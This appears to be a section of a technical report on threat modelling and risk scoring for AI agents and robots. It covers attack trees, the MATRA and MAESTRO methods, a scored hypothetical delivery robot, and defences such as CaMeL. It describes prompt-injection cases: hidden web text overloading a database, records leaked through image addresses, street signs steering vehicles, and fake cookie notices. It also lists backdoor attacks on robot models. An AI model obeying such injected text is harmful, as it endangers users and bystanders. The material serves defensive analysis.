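Schildbach calls security largely separate from functional safety and says engineers can tackle it independently. That may work as a division of labour, but a security analyst can't simply copy the safety levels. A cautious approach is to keep the severity rating, set exposure to 4 for any situation the machine ever enters, and reassess controllability for a hostile event. The drawback is that more hazards end up near the top, and every potentially fatal one gets at least a B unless people can generally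 control it.

### When does a limit lower the rating?

Some cars' steering units accept parking commands only at very low speed. A forged parking command can therefore cause only the swerve at walking pace, which needs no special level, rather than the motorway swerve in the table, which is level D.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate the hazard as if the system had no internal safety mechanisms, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), so they can't claim this benefit at the start. The limit then inherits the hazard's level, and engineers have to develop it to level D. Other parts of the system can receive a lower level only if they and the limit are sufficiently independent and each can meet the safety requirement alone.

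Two programs on the same control unit count as independent only if engineers can show that neither interferes with the other, for example by writing to the other's memory or using up its processing time. Otherwise, engineers must develop both to the higher level. The limit also depends on trustworthy data. If the steering unit receives the car's speed over a shared network, someone who can forge that message can make a fast car appear to be parking.

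Likewise, a robot's speed or force limit should lower the rating only if the model can't change it directly or through its tools.

| Speed limit on the delivery robot | Can the model get past it? | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt | Yes, by not following it | None |
| A maximum speed that the model enters in each tool call | Yes | None |
| A setting on the server | Yes, if one of its tools can edit settings | None if such a tool exists |
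| Approval by another language model | Possibly, because the same text may mislead both | Little |
| A cap in the motor controller's software | Only if it can install updates | Full, if updates need separate approval |
| Gears that prevent a higher speed | No | Full |

Liu and colleagues advise caution about having one model approve another's actions, because the two may be versions of the same model, use similar prompts or rely on the same false data about the scene.

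A limit that the model can't change may still limit the wrong thing. A robot arm that presses with at most 20 newtons is fairly safe with an open hand but dangerous when it holds a knife. The delivery robot's speed limit doesn't help if the robot drives slowly off a kerb into traffic.

Stopping isn't always safe either. Schildbach observes that ISO 26262 mostly assumes a car is safe once a faulty function has switched off, which isn't true of an automated vehicle in motion. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which attackers used a robot's own safety triggers to make it stop repeatedly. An emergency stop therefore lowers the risk that the delivery robot hits someone, but not the risk that it gets stuck on a crossing.

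### Models that reach a motor through something else

A model may have the power to cause physical action without controlling any motor itself. In its list of dangers from attacks on embodied AI, *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) links the misuse of an agent's tools to unsafe actuator commands. The table gives examples of routes from a model to physical action.

| Route | What the model sends | What happens | A limit that could count |
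|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home service | A request to open the shutters | A motor raises them | A switch at the window that disables remote control |
| Vehicle function | A request to open the boot | The latch releases | The car refuses while it is moving |
| Industrial controller | A new target temperature | A heater runs for longer | A separate cut-out at a fixed temperature |
| Another agent | A report that the path is clear | Another robot drives on | The other robot's own obstacle sensor |

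A tool's name may not reveal that it can cause physical action. For example, if an office system unlocks the door whenever a meeting begins, anyone who can create a meeting with a calendar tool can open the door. An analyst therefore has to find out which other systems act on each tool's output and whether they check it independently. A model can also cause physical action through a person, such as an operator who follows its advice.

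### AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as water treatment. The voluntary guidance sorts established and potential uses of AI by their place in a plant's control hierarchy.

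| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Provide data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Detect anomalies, balance loads, maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or production line | Detect early signs of faults and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predict maintenance needs, advise operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improve workflows, analyse plant and office data |

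According to CISA, plants typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. Some local controllers already run small predictive models, and some industrial devices have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. CISA also expects more devices whose AI can change how a process is controlled.

A system's level in this hierarchy is a poor measure of its authority. A model at level 1 that only raises an alarm can do less than an agent on the business network that can change a target temperature. A model's authority depends on whether it can send anything back to the controllers. The guidance recommends that plants push data out to AI systems without giving those systems permanent access to the control network. If data can travel only outwards, the model can affect the plant only through people or other systems that act on its output.

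The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. Plants should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI fails. Where AI updates the control logic, the agencies suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or points at which a person can intervene.

Human involvement counts as an independent limit only if the person has enough time and a separate source of information. For example, someone who approves a valve change after reading only the model's summary adds little protection. The guidance warns that problems with active AI control can escalate before operators notice them, and that operators who depend on AI can lose the skills to run equipment manually.

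### From a wrong decision to a harmful movement

A model can choose a harmful action that its robot never completes. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two success rates for attacks on robots:

planning success rate = tasks in which the plan meets the attacker's goal / all tasks

execution success rate = tasks in which the final physical state meets the attacker's goal / all tasks

If an attack produces the desired plan in 60 of 100 tasks and the desired physical result in 24, its planning rate is 60 percent and its execution rate is 24 percent. The other 36 plans may fail because the robot can't reach an object or lacks a necessary skill, or because a collision check stops it. Tests that end with the model's answer, such as those with printed notes in which no robot arm moved, don't measure the gap between these two rates.

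Vision-language-action models may skip the plan, so researchers have to judge an attack on them by the movement and its result. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected, 25 concern these models. At least six of the 25 include tests on a real robot, and at least nine used only simulation. The table shows some of these records.

| Attack | Year | How it works | Where researchers tested it |
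|---|---|---|---|
| GoBA | 2025 | A physical object triggers behaviour hidden in training | Simulation and real robot |
| UPA-RFAS | 2025 | A printed patch misdirects the model | Simulation and real robot |
| State Backdoor | 2026 | The robot's recorded state triggers hidden behaviour | Simulation and real robot |
| *Phantom Menace* | 2026 | Physical signals corrupt the sensors' readings | Simulation and real robot |
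| FreezeVLA | 2025 | Altered images make the model stop acting | Simulation |
| SilentDrift | 2026 | Hidden behaviour adds small errors to a series of movements | Simulation |

The tests on real robots are good evidence that such attacks can reach the motors, but weaker evidence of how much harm would follow. Liu and colleagues advise researchers to run dangerous tests at low speed and low force, with soft targets, a safety cage and a separate emergency stop. These precautions are sensible, but they reduce the robot's physical authority, so an analyst still has to estimate how severe the same movement would be without them.

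Another weakness of the execution rate is that it counts only whether the attacker's goal was achieved. If a hijacked robot knocks someone over but never reaches the place the attacker chose, the attack counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues also recommend measuring collisions, deviations from the intended path and violations of safety rules. These measures are more useful than the attacker's success for rating physical authority.

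### Do payments and deletions belong on the same scale?

Ma and colleagues contrast physical actions, whose consequences are often irreversible, with reversible digital outputs such as text and recommendations. The contrast is weaker for agents that can spend money or delete files. Paying a fraudster or deleting a file that has no backup may be irreversible, whereas a resident can lower a raised shutter within seconds.

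Rating injury and financial loss on a single scale requires someone to decide how much money is equivalent to a broken leg, and that decision isn't visible in the final rating. In the Gemini study, combining different harms gave opening a window the same rating as stealing emails. Separate ratings avoid this, though an operator whose agent can cause both kinds of harm may still want a single list of priorities.

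Reversibility is still worth recording for both, including who can undo the action, how long they have and what damage remains afterwards. Designers can often make a digital action reversible by holding a payment for a day or keeping deleted files for a month. As with a speed limit, the delay should lower the rating only if the model can't shorten it or permanently delete the kept files.

Some deletions also belong on the physical scale, because equipment depends on the deleted data. If an agent deletes the temperature limits from a plant's alarm system, no equipment moves, but operators may get no warning the next time a tank overheats.

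## How is a whole path from entry to action scored?

An analyst has to rate the whole path from an exposed input to a powerful output, because separate ratings for inputs and actions leave out the connections between them. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee topped Valasek and Miller's list partly because its radio shared a network with the brakes. On the delivery robot, a camera that reads shop signs is harmless if nothing acts on the text. Similarly, a motor controller that executes every command does no harm unless an attacker can send it one.

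*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to software. It counts a weakness in an agent as a real risk only if an attacker can use it to get from an outside entry point to a security-critical operation despite the agent's safeguards. The tool maps an agent's components, looks for such paths and then tries to carry out the attacks. In five widely used coding agents, it found 70 paths, an average of 14 per agent, and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities. If each path leads to at most one vulnerability, the tool failed to exploit more than a third of the paths, though some of those may still be exploitable. The confirmed flaws were familiar software flaws, such as code injection, so the proportion could be quite different for signs and motors.

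### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into smaller and smaller steps. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with the example of a safe. The goal, opening the safe, is the root of the tree. Below it are four ways to get there: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or having installed it badly beforehand. The analyst breaks each of these down until every branch ends in a single action, called a leaf.

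Branches join at either an OR node, where the attacker needs only one of the branches below, or an AND node, where the attacker needs all of them. Overhearing the combination, for instance, is an AND node because the attacker must listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the numbers.

The analyst then gives each leaf a value and works upwards. The rule for combining values depends on what they measure. The first two rows of this table come from Schneier, and the last comes from probability theory.

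| Value | At an OR node | At an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | Possible if any branch is possible | Possible only if every branch is possible |
| Cost to the attacker | Cost of the cheapest branch | Sum of all branches |
| Probability, if branches are independent | 1 minus the product of the chances of failure | Product of the chances of success |

An analyst can also use a tree to test a countermeasure before anyone pays for it. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Suppose the owner pays that person more, and the necessary bribe rises to $80,000. The attacker then switches to another method that costs $60,000. The countermeasure adds $60,000 to the cost of bribery but only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe.

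The tree contains only the attacks that somebody thought of. Schneier therefore recommends passing it to other people so they can add to it, possibly over several months. Some of this work can be reused because trees for different goals can share branches. For an agent, the branch for manipulating the model would appear in almost every tree.

### How MATRA works

Van hamme and colleagues build their method, MATRA, around attack trees. It has four stages:

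1. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram of the system, with its data stores, outside parties and trust boundaries, and uses it to list the assets.
2. The system's owner rates the harm if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, as low, moderate or high. The analyst turns these ratings into impact scenarios, such as customer records leaving the database.
3. The analyst draws an attack tree with an impact scenario at the root. Directly below it are the objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve. Each objective divides into techniques, such as indirect prompt injection, and each technique into vectors, the specific places where it could work in this system, such as a support email.
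4. The analyst rates the likelihood of each vector, combines these ratings up the tree and multiplies the result by the impact.

The second stage also limits which attackers the analyst considers. A competitor or a customer stays in the analysis only if they have a believable motive and a way to reach the system.

The likelihood of a vector depends on two ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the attack requires, so an unskilled attacker has a high fit with an easy attack and a low fit with a hard one. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the attack gets past the controls already in place. A lookup table combines them:

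| Capability fit | Low chance of success | Moderate chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Within an objective, MATRA takes the highest likelihood, because an attacker will choose the easiest vector. Across objectives, it takes the lowest, because the attack fails if any objective fails:

scenario likelihood = lowest, across objectives, of the highest vector likelihood in each

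The risk score is likelihood times impact, each rated low (1), moderate (2) or high (3), so the only possible scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9.

Under this rule, blocking one objective can reduce a scenario's likelihood from high to low, which no single obstacle could do in the averaged ratings of Google's assistants.

### Theft and accidents in the OpenClaw case

Van hamme and colleagues tried the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In their example, a developer who runs a small online booking platform uses the agent. The agent takes instructions through the messaging app Telegram, answers customers' emails, runs commands on the developer's computer and queries the live database. The scores are expert ratings of this imagined deployment, not results of attacks on it.

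The analysis found seven assets and nine impact scenarios. Eight of the scenarios have high impact, so the order of the nine depends mostly on likelihood. The table gives the published scores for the three scenarios that Van hamme and colleagues describe in detail, all of which have high impact.

| Scenario and source | Controls | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer records by a malicious customer | None | High | 9 |
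| The same | Network sandbox | High | 9 |
| The same | Sandbox, approved email recipients and cleaned output | Low | 3 |
| Overloaded database, caused by a competitor | None | High | 9 |
| The same | Limits on queries | Low | 3 |
| Corrupted booking records, by accident | None | Moderate | 6 |
| The same | Read-only database access | Low | 3 |

The theft has two objectives: to manipulate the model through a support email and to get the records out. None of the controls in the table makes the first less likely, so any improvement must come from blocking the ways the records can leave.

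The network sandbox cuts the agent's command line off from the internet, but the agent can still email the records through the messaging tool, which runs outside the sandbox. It can also put the records into the web address of an image in its Telegram reply, and the app sends them to the attacker's server when it automatically fetches the image. The score stays at 9 because the easiest remaining route is as easy as before. It falls to 3 only when the agent can email only approved recipients and other software removes suspicious web addresses from its replies.

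The sandbox closed a route, but the score doesn't reflect this. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at the full attack surface, meaning all the feasible vectors together. The score also misses differences at the bottom of the scale. When impact is high, the lowest possible score is 3, so a control that only just reduces likelihood to low gets the same score as one that makes the attack impossible.

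The competitor's attack starts from a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. Hidden text on the page makes the agent pair every booking in the database with every other. With 100,000 bookings, that would produce 10 billion rows and leave no capacity for paying customers. A time limit on queries would stop the attack, but the sandbox would not, because the agent needs database access to do its job.

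The records can be corrupted without an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a valid database command that omits the "unpaid" condition. Customers with confirmed bookings receive cancellations, and the payment system tries to refund them. Read-only access prevents this mistake, but it also prevents the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings. Van hamme and colleagues suggest instead that a person confirm each change before it becomes permanent. Both controls work only if the agent can't use other credentials, and in this deployment the database password is in a file in the agent's workspace.

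The risk score of 6 for accidental corruption depends on two choices. First, the case study's impact table rates this accident as moderate, but the scenario uses the high rating for deliberate corruption because MATRA takes the highest impact across all sources. With moderate impact, the risk would be 4 without read-only access and 2 with it. Second, Van hamme and colleagues cap the likelihood of an accident at the chance that the model makes the mistake, which they rate as moderate. Without that cap, a moderate chance of error and no controls would give a high likelihood in the lookup table, and the risk would be 9. Read-only access lowers the score in every version, so the case for using it is stronger than the case for any particular score.

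### What the highest and lowest ratings leave out

Van hamme and colleagues use coarse scales and a written rating for every node to constrain their expert judgement. They have applied MATRA to only one agent working alone, and think it may need extending for agents that pass messages to each other. They also warn that the rule of taking the highest and lowest ratings may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact.

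Suppose an attacker has three independent ways to get data out, each with a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, so taking the highest value, 30 percent, understates it. When several objectives must all succeed, taking the lowest value overstates the chance. If two independent objectives each have a 50 percent chance, both succeed 25 percent of the time, but the lowest value is 50 percent.

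Each of these errors can go in only one direction. The chance that at least one of several attacks works is never below the highest single chance, and the chance that all of them work is never above the lowest. There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel in a tree with both kinds of node.

The steps and routes in attacks on agents are often far from independent, which makes both errors smaller. The same hidden text contains the instructions to read the records and to send them, so a model that follows one will probably follow the other. The lowest value is then a better estimate than the product. Three routes that depend on the model accepting the same text will also tend to work or fail together.

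Other tree methods use nearly the same rule. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare assistant, scores each risk by its most plausible path and multiplies likelihood by impact. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, replace the ratings with the CVSS exploitability score E, the same formula that the car standard borrows. They divide a path into preconditions, such as a stolen login, and the attack that follows, such as a prompt injection:

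path score = lower of (highest E among the preconditions, E of the attack)

Impact is added only once, at the goal, which avoids counting the same harm several times along a path and lets the same stolen-login branch be reused for several goals.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's method can overstate how much a defence helps. If at least half of the possible preconditions are complex to achieve, the method treats the attack that follows as complex too. In one of their examples, two preconditions are both easy, and a defence makes one of them complex. By the CVSS formula, the score of the attack itself then falls from 2.84 to 1.62, even though an attacker who uses the other precondition would find the attack as easy as before.

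### Causal graphs and MAESTRO

An attack tree starts from a single harm, so an analyst needs a separate tree for each harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun instead propose a causal threat graph that can include many inputs and harms. Its nodes are stages of the agent's work, and its arrows show how a compromise at one stage leads to a compromise at the next. Each arrow is labelled with the attacker's technique and its preconditions, and the analyst marks the arrows that a defence could cut.

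A graph is particularly useful for attacks in which one tool sets up another. For example, an agent might write a file with one tool and later read it with another, and neither step would look suspicious on its own. The graph can also include a step from one agent to the next. Because the graph has no loops, a poisoned memory that returns to the prompt in a later task needs new nodes for that task.

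Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the graph to define privilege-escalation distance, the smallest number of arrows between any untrusted input and any privileged action. A higher number is supposed to mean more barriers. On the delivery robot, the words on a sign pass through the vision model, the prompt builder, the language model and the orchestrator before they affect the motor controller, so that path has five arrows. If a technician's service port connects directly to the controller, that path has only one.

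The robot's overall distance is therefore 1, set by an input that few people can reach. The five arrows from the sign also offer less protection than they appear to, because none of those stages in this design checks whether the resulting movement is safe. The measure would be more useful if each arrow were weighted by difficulty, which the definition allows.

A graph also makes it easy to draw paths that nobody could follow. Nagaraja and colleagues guard against this in their analysis of a ground robot by linking every chain that crosses two or more trust boundaries to at least one published attack. But a new kind of attack has no publication to support it.

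MAESTRO is more of a checklist. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers, each with a list of typical threats:

- the foundation model
- data operations
- agent frameworks
- deployment and infrastructure
- evaluation and monitoring
- security and compliance
- the ecosystem in which agents deal with users and each other

The analyst examines each layer in turn, then looks for threats that cross layers. In one of Huang's examples, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and uses that access to alter the agent's stored data, which corrupts the model's next update.

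The main benefit is coverage, because an analyst who starts from the wheels and works backwards could easily overlook the monitoring software, which an attacker might alter to hide an attack. Huang tells analysts to rate likelihood and impact but gives no scales or formula, so two teams could find the same threats and rank them differently. None of the seven layers is for sensors or actuators. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released in June for open peer review, has ten layers in three domains.

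*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) gives an example of findings that are more serious together than separately. Its scanning tool, TITO, found nine threats in the code of a typical agent with access to a command line, files and a database. Four were of medium severity, each a place where data passed between components unchecked. Together they meant that nothing checked the data anywhere between the user and the database. MATRA's rule can miss this kind of interaction. The example comes from the tool's makers, who don't report how many of its findings they confirmed by running an attack.

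### Scoring six interfaces of the delivery robot

An analyst can rank the delivery robot's interfaces by scoring the path that starts at each one. The scales and scores below are invented for this illustration.

The task queue contains the dispatchers' typed instructions. Voice input is what customers say to the robot through a microphone, and camera text is any legible writing in the street. Map updates come from a map that anyone can edit, but the operator removes all written notes and keeps only positions, closures and speed limits. An outside company runs a tool server, which might provide weather reports, and the server's descriptions and replies enter the prompt. The service port is a connector inside the casing that technicians use to load new software onto the motor controller. That controller enforces a speed cap that the language model can't change.

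| Score | Reachability | Input complexity | Physical authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Anyone online | Unrestricted language, or whole programs | Wheels and locks, with no independent limit |
| 4 | Anyone who can leave something on the route | Short free text | Wheels and locks, below the speed cap |
| 3 | Anyone near the robot at the right moment | Many kinds of structured data | The route only |
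| 2 | Someone with a login or control of a supplier | A few kinds of structured data | One lock |
| 1 | Someone with time alone inside the casing | One code or number | Lights and sounds |

The task queue, voice, camera text and tool server all get 5 for complexity and 4 for authority. Text from all four ends up in the same prompt, and any text in the prompt might influence any tool call. The service port gets 5 for both, because a technician can load any program there, including one without the speed cap.

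Several ways of combining the three scores are plausible. Adding them lets a high score make up for a low one. Multiplying them penalises low scores more heavily. The weakest-link rule takes the lowest score, on the assumption that an attack is only as easy as its hardest step.

| Interface | Reachability | Complexity | Authority | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera text | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 80 | 4 |
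| Voice | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 60 | 3 |
| Task queue | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 40 | 2 |
| Outside tool server | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 40 | 2 |
| Map update | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| Service port | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 1 |

Camera text ranks first and voice second under all three formulas. Camera text scores at least as high as voice on every criterion, and voice scores at least as high as the task queue, so no formula can reverse this order unless it lowers the result when a score goes up.

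The tool server ties with the task queue under any formula that uses only these scores. An analyst could break the tie by asking how many robots an attacker would affect. A stolen login might give access to one restaurant's deliveries, while a corrupt tool server could send the same text to the whole fleet.

The ranks of the service port and the map update change with the formula. The service port is joint third by sum but last by product and by lowest score. The map update is last by sum, fifth by product and joint third by lowest score. Camera text's first place also depends on using formulas that include all three criteria, since sorting by authority alone would put the service port first.

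The ranking by product also depends on how the analyst numbers the scale. A score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much as a score of 2, so a scale from 3 to 7 would be as legitimate as one from 1 to 5. Adding two points to every score gives the service port 3 × 7 × 7 = 147 and the map update 7 × 4 × 5 = 140, which reverses their order. Ranking by sum or by lowest score gives the same order on both scales.

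MATRA's weakest-link rule takes the lowest likelihood among steps that must all succeed, but physical authority measures harm and is not a step in the attack. It makes more sense to take the lower of reachability and complexity and multiply it by authority. That gives 16 for camera text, 12 for voice, 8 each for the task queue and the tool server, 6 for the map update and 5 for the service port, which is the same order as the product of all three scores.

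Small changes in the scores matter at least as much as the formula:

| Change | New scores | Sum | Product | Lowest | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator leaves public notes in the map update | 5, 5, 4 | 14 | 100 | 4 | Map update moves to first place, or joint first by lowest score |
| The analyst rates a false route as badly as any other action below the cap | 5, 2, 4 | 11 | 40 | 2 | Map update ties with the task queue under every formula |
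| A dishonest supplier's employee can open the casing | 2, 5, 5 | 12 | 50 | 2 | Service port rises to joint second, third or joint third |

The public notes have the largest effect because they change two scores. They turn a structured feed into free text from strangers, and they give that text a way into the prompt. An analyst would learn more by first establishing whether the feed includes public notes than by deciding whether to add or multiply the scores.

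A table of single interfaces still can't represent an attack that needs two of them. If the operator adds a check that releases a lock only at the delivery address, a sign can no longer open a compartment in the wrong street by itself. A false map update can't either, because it changes only the route and the recorded position of the address. Together they might succeed, because the update could make the check pass in the wrong place while the sign supplies the request to unlock. An attack tree would join these two steps at an AND node, and the analyst would see that the map update, which ranks near the bottom of the table on its own, makes the sign dangerous again.

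## Which defences follow from the ranking?

Camera text ranked first among the delivery robot's six interfaces because it scored 4 or 5 on every criterion. A defence can therefore limit who can put words in front of the camera, how those words can affect the model, or what the model can do with the wheels and locks. Valasek and Miller recommended defending cars at every stage of an attack because no single barrier was likely to hold. They noted that even Microsoft and Google couldn't produce a web browser that went a few months without a critical security patch.

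### Removing channels and authenticating sources

The easiest way to reduce reachability is to remove a channel that nobody needs. In the scoring example, removing public notes lowered the map update's product from 100 to 30, but the operator also lost some useful information, such as a resident's warning about a broken gate.

Some channels cannot be removed. For example, Valasek and Miller expected cars to exchange collision warnings by radio, so a unit with a wireless connection would have to be able to send messages that brake or steer the car.

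A designer who keeps a channel can restrict who uses it. A login or digital signature lets the robot's server reject tasks from outsiders. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guideline, describes an email assistant that reads messages only from trusted senders. Such an assistant ignores legitimate messages from everyone else, and it can still read a stranger's text that a trusted sender forwards.

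Authentication doesn't work for street signs because, as Burbano and colleagues point out, a public street has no closed set of trusted people. They also consider text filtering workable only in highly constrained settings. A vehicle that ignored all writing would be immune to malicious signs, but it couldn't follow a sign held up by a flagger at roadworks, which is already difficult for autonomous vehicles. With the same defence, the delivery robot couldn't read house numbers.

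A filter that blocks only certain phrases interferes less with normal use but is easier to evade. In examples from the *CHAI* driving tests, signs in Chinese and Spanish made the model turn left, as did the mixed phrase "Turn izquierda".

Burbano and colleagues want the agent to decide whether an instruction is appropriate given its physical state, surroundings and mission. That is probably the right goal, but a learned component would have to make the decision. In their test, GPT-4o identified a likely collision but still followed the sign.

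A cruder rule, which is easier to enforce in ordinary software, lets street text slow or stop the robot but never start it, change its destination or release a lock. The robot would then obey a "Stop" sign but ignore a "Proceed" sign, whoever held it. An attacker could still strand it on a crossing, and a road worker who wanted to wave it through would have to call the operator.

### Detecting injected instructions

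If untrusted text has to reach the model, the designer can try to find the instructions in it or make the model less likely to follow them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. Developers can train the model to give data less authority than the user's request. A separate model can delete suspected instructions, or a program can mark the untrusted text or repeat the user's task after it. These methods are often easy to add to an existing agent, but they generally depend on learned behaviour and give no firm guarantee.

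These defences have a poor record against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change the attack until it works. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing defences for agents that operate a computer as fragile. One learns from examples of attacks and fails on new ones, and another uses a language model as an auditor, which attackers can poison. The paper also cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), in which stronger adaptive attacks got past defences. Similarly, new safeguards in Google's assistant blocked the original delayed instruction but not the version that Yair developed against them.

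In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because an attacker will look for the other 1 percent.

The main drawback of a detector is false alarms. Suppose 2,000 robots each read 400 pieces of text a day, and ten of those 800,000 pieces are malicious. A detector that catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless text would raise about 8,000 false alarms a day and about ten real ones, so only about one alarm in 800 would be an attack.

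Making the detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Foerster and colleagues found this trade-off when they used two models to look for fake cookie notices in advertisements. A narrow check raised few false alarms but missed other kinds of attack, and a broader one blocked too much legitimate work. A detector is still worth having as an extra layer because it makes attacks harder, but it doesn't justify a lower rating for input complexity.

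### Separating the planner from untrusted text

A stronger defence keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans the work and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted material. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by variable names and never receives their contents.

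Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this pattern and fixes a flaw in it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a new step to the plan, but can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. The assistant then carries out the right plan with the wrong recipient. CaMeL handles the request like this:

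1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Values derived from the notes inherit the notes' tags.
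5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If the policy allows sending only to trusted recipients, the interpreter blocks an unknown address or asks the user to approve it.

The protection depends largely on the policy, which someone has to write and maintain. If the policy allows any recipient, the attack on Bob's address succeeds just as it would without the tags.

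*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office and banking tasks for agents, with comparable task performance. It treats this as a better trade-off than prompt-based defences offer. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced usefulness more in AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. Across five models, the success rate on 112 tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planners seem to cope better with the restrictions.

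Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's reply before any reply exists, so the researchers had to add a description of the reply format to every tool.

### CaMeL's successors

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a team of agents. In their demonstration, a user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated this text as untrusted and kept to their original plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and sent the email.

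Multi-CaMeL divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the data. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attempts for each model and design.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
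|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for nearly all the successful attacks, so the averages overstate the benefit for current models. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it may not be immune to stronger attacks than the benchmark's. Multi-CaMeL's design is a better argument for using it, because injected text cannot enter the planner's instructions. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

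CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. The software converts the program into a finite set of states and searches every possible path for a violation of a rule, such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". If it finds a violation, it returns that path to the planner, which can repair the program.

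This would suit the delivery robot, since the server could check the plan while the robot was still at the restaurant and reject it if it would unlock a compartment before arrival. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. It also depends on keeping the programs simple. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's dynamic typing and error handling make this kind of advance analysis difficult.

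A robot moving through a changing street can't plan as easily as an email assistant. The closest test is Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their planner never sees the screen, so it has to write a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a pop-up or a failed click. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo.

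Foerster and colleagues say that the design keeps up to 57 percent of a frontier model's performance. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 62 of 109 tasks when given five attempts at each. The 109 tasks appear to be the ones it had completed without the protection. It completed 31 (28 percent) on a single attempt, which is the more relevant figure for a robot that can't repeat a delivery five times. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as the unprotected one. Fides, a related design that calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

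The fixed program also does not prevent what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which an attacker makes the agent take the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Checks against the page's underlying code stopped the attack on some advertisements but not others, and a second model did not reliably distinguish fake notices from real ones.

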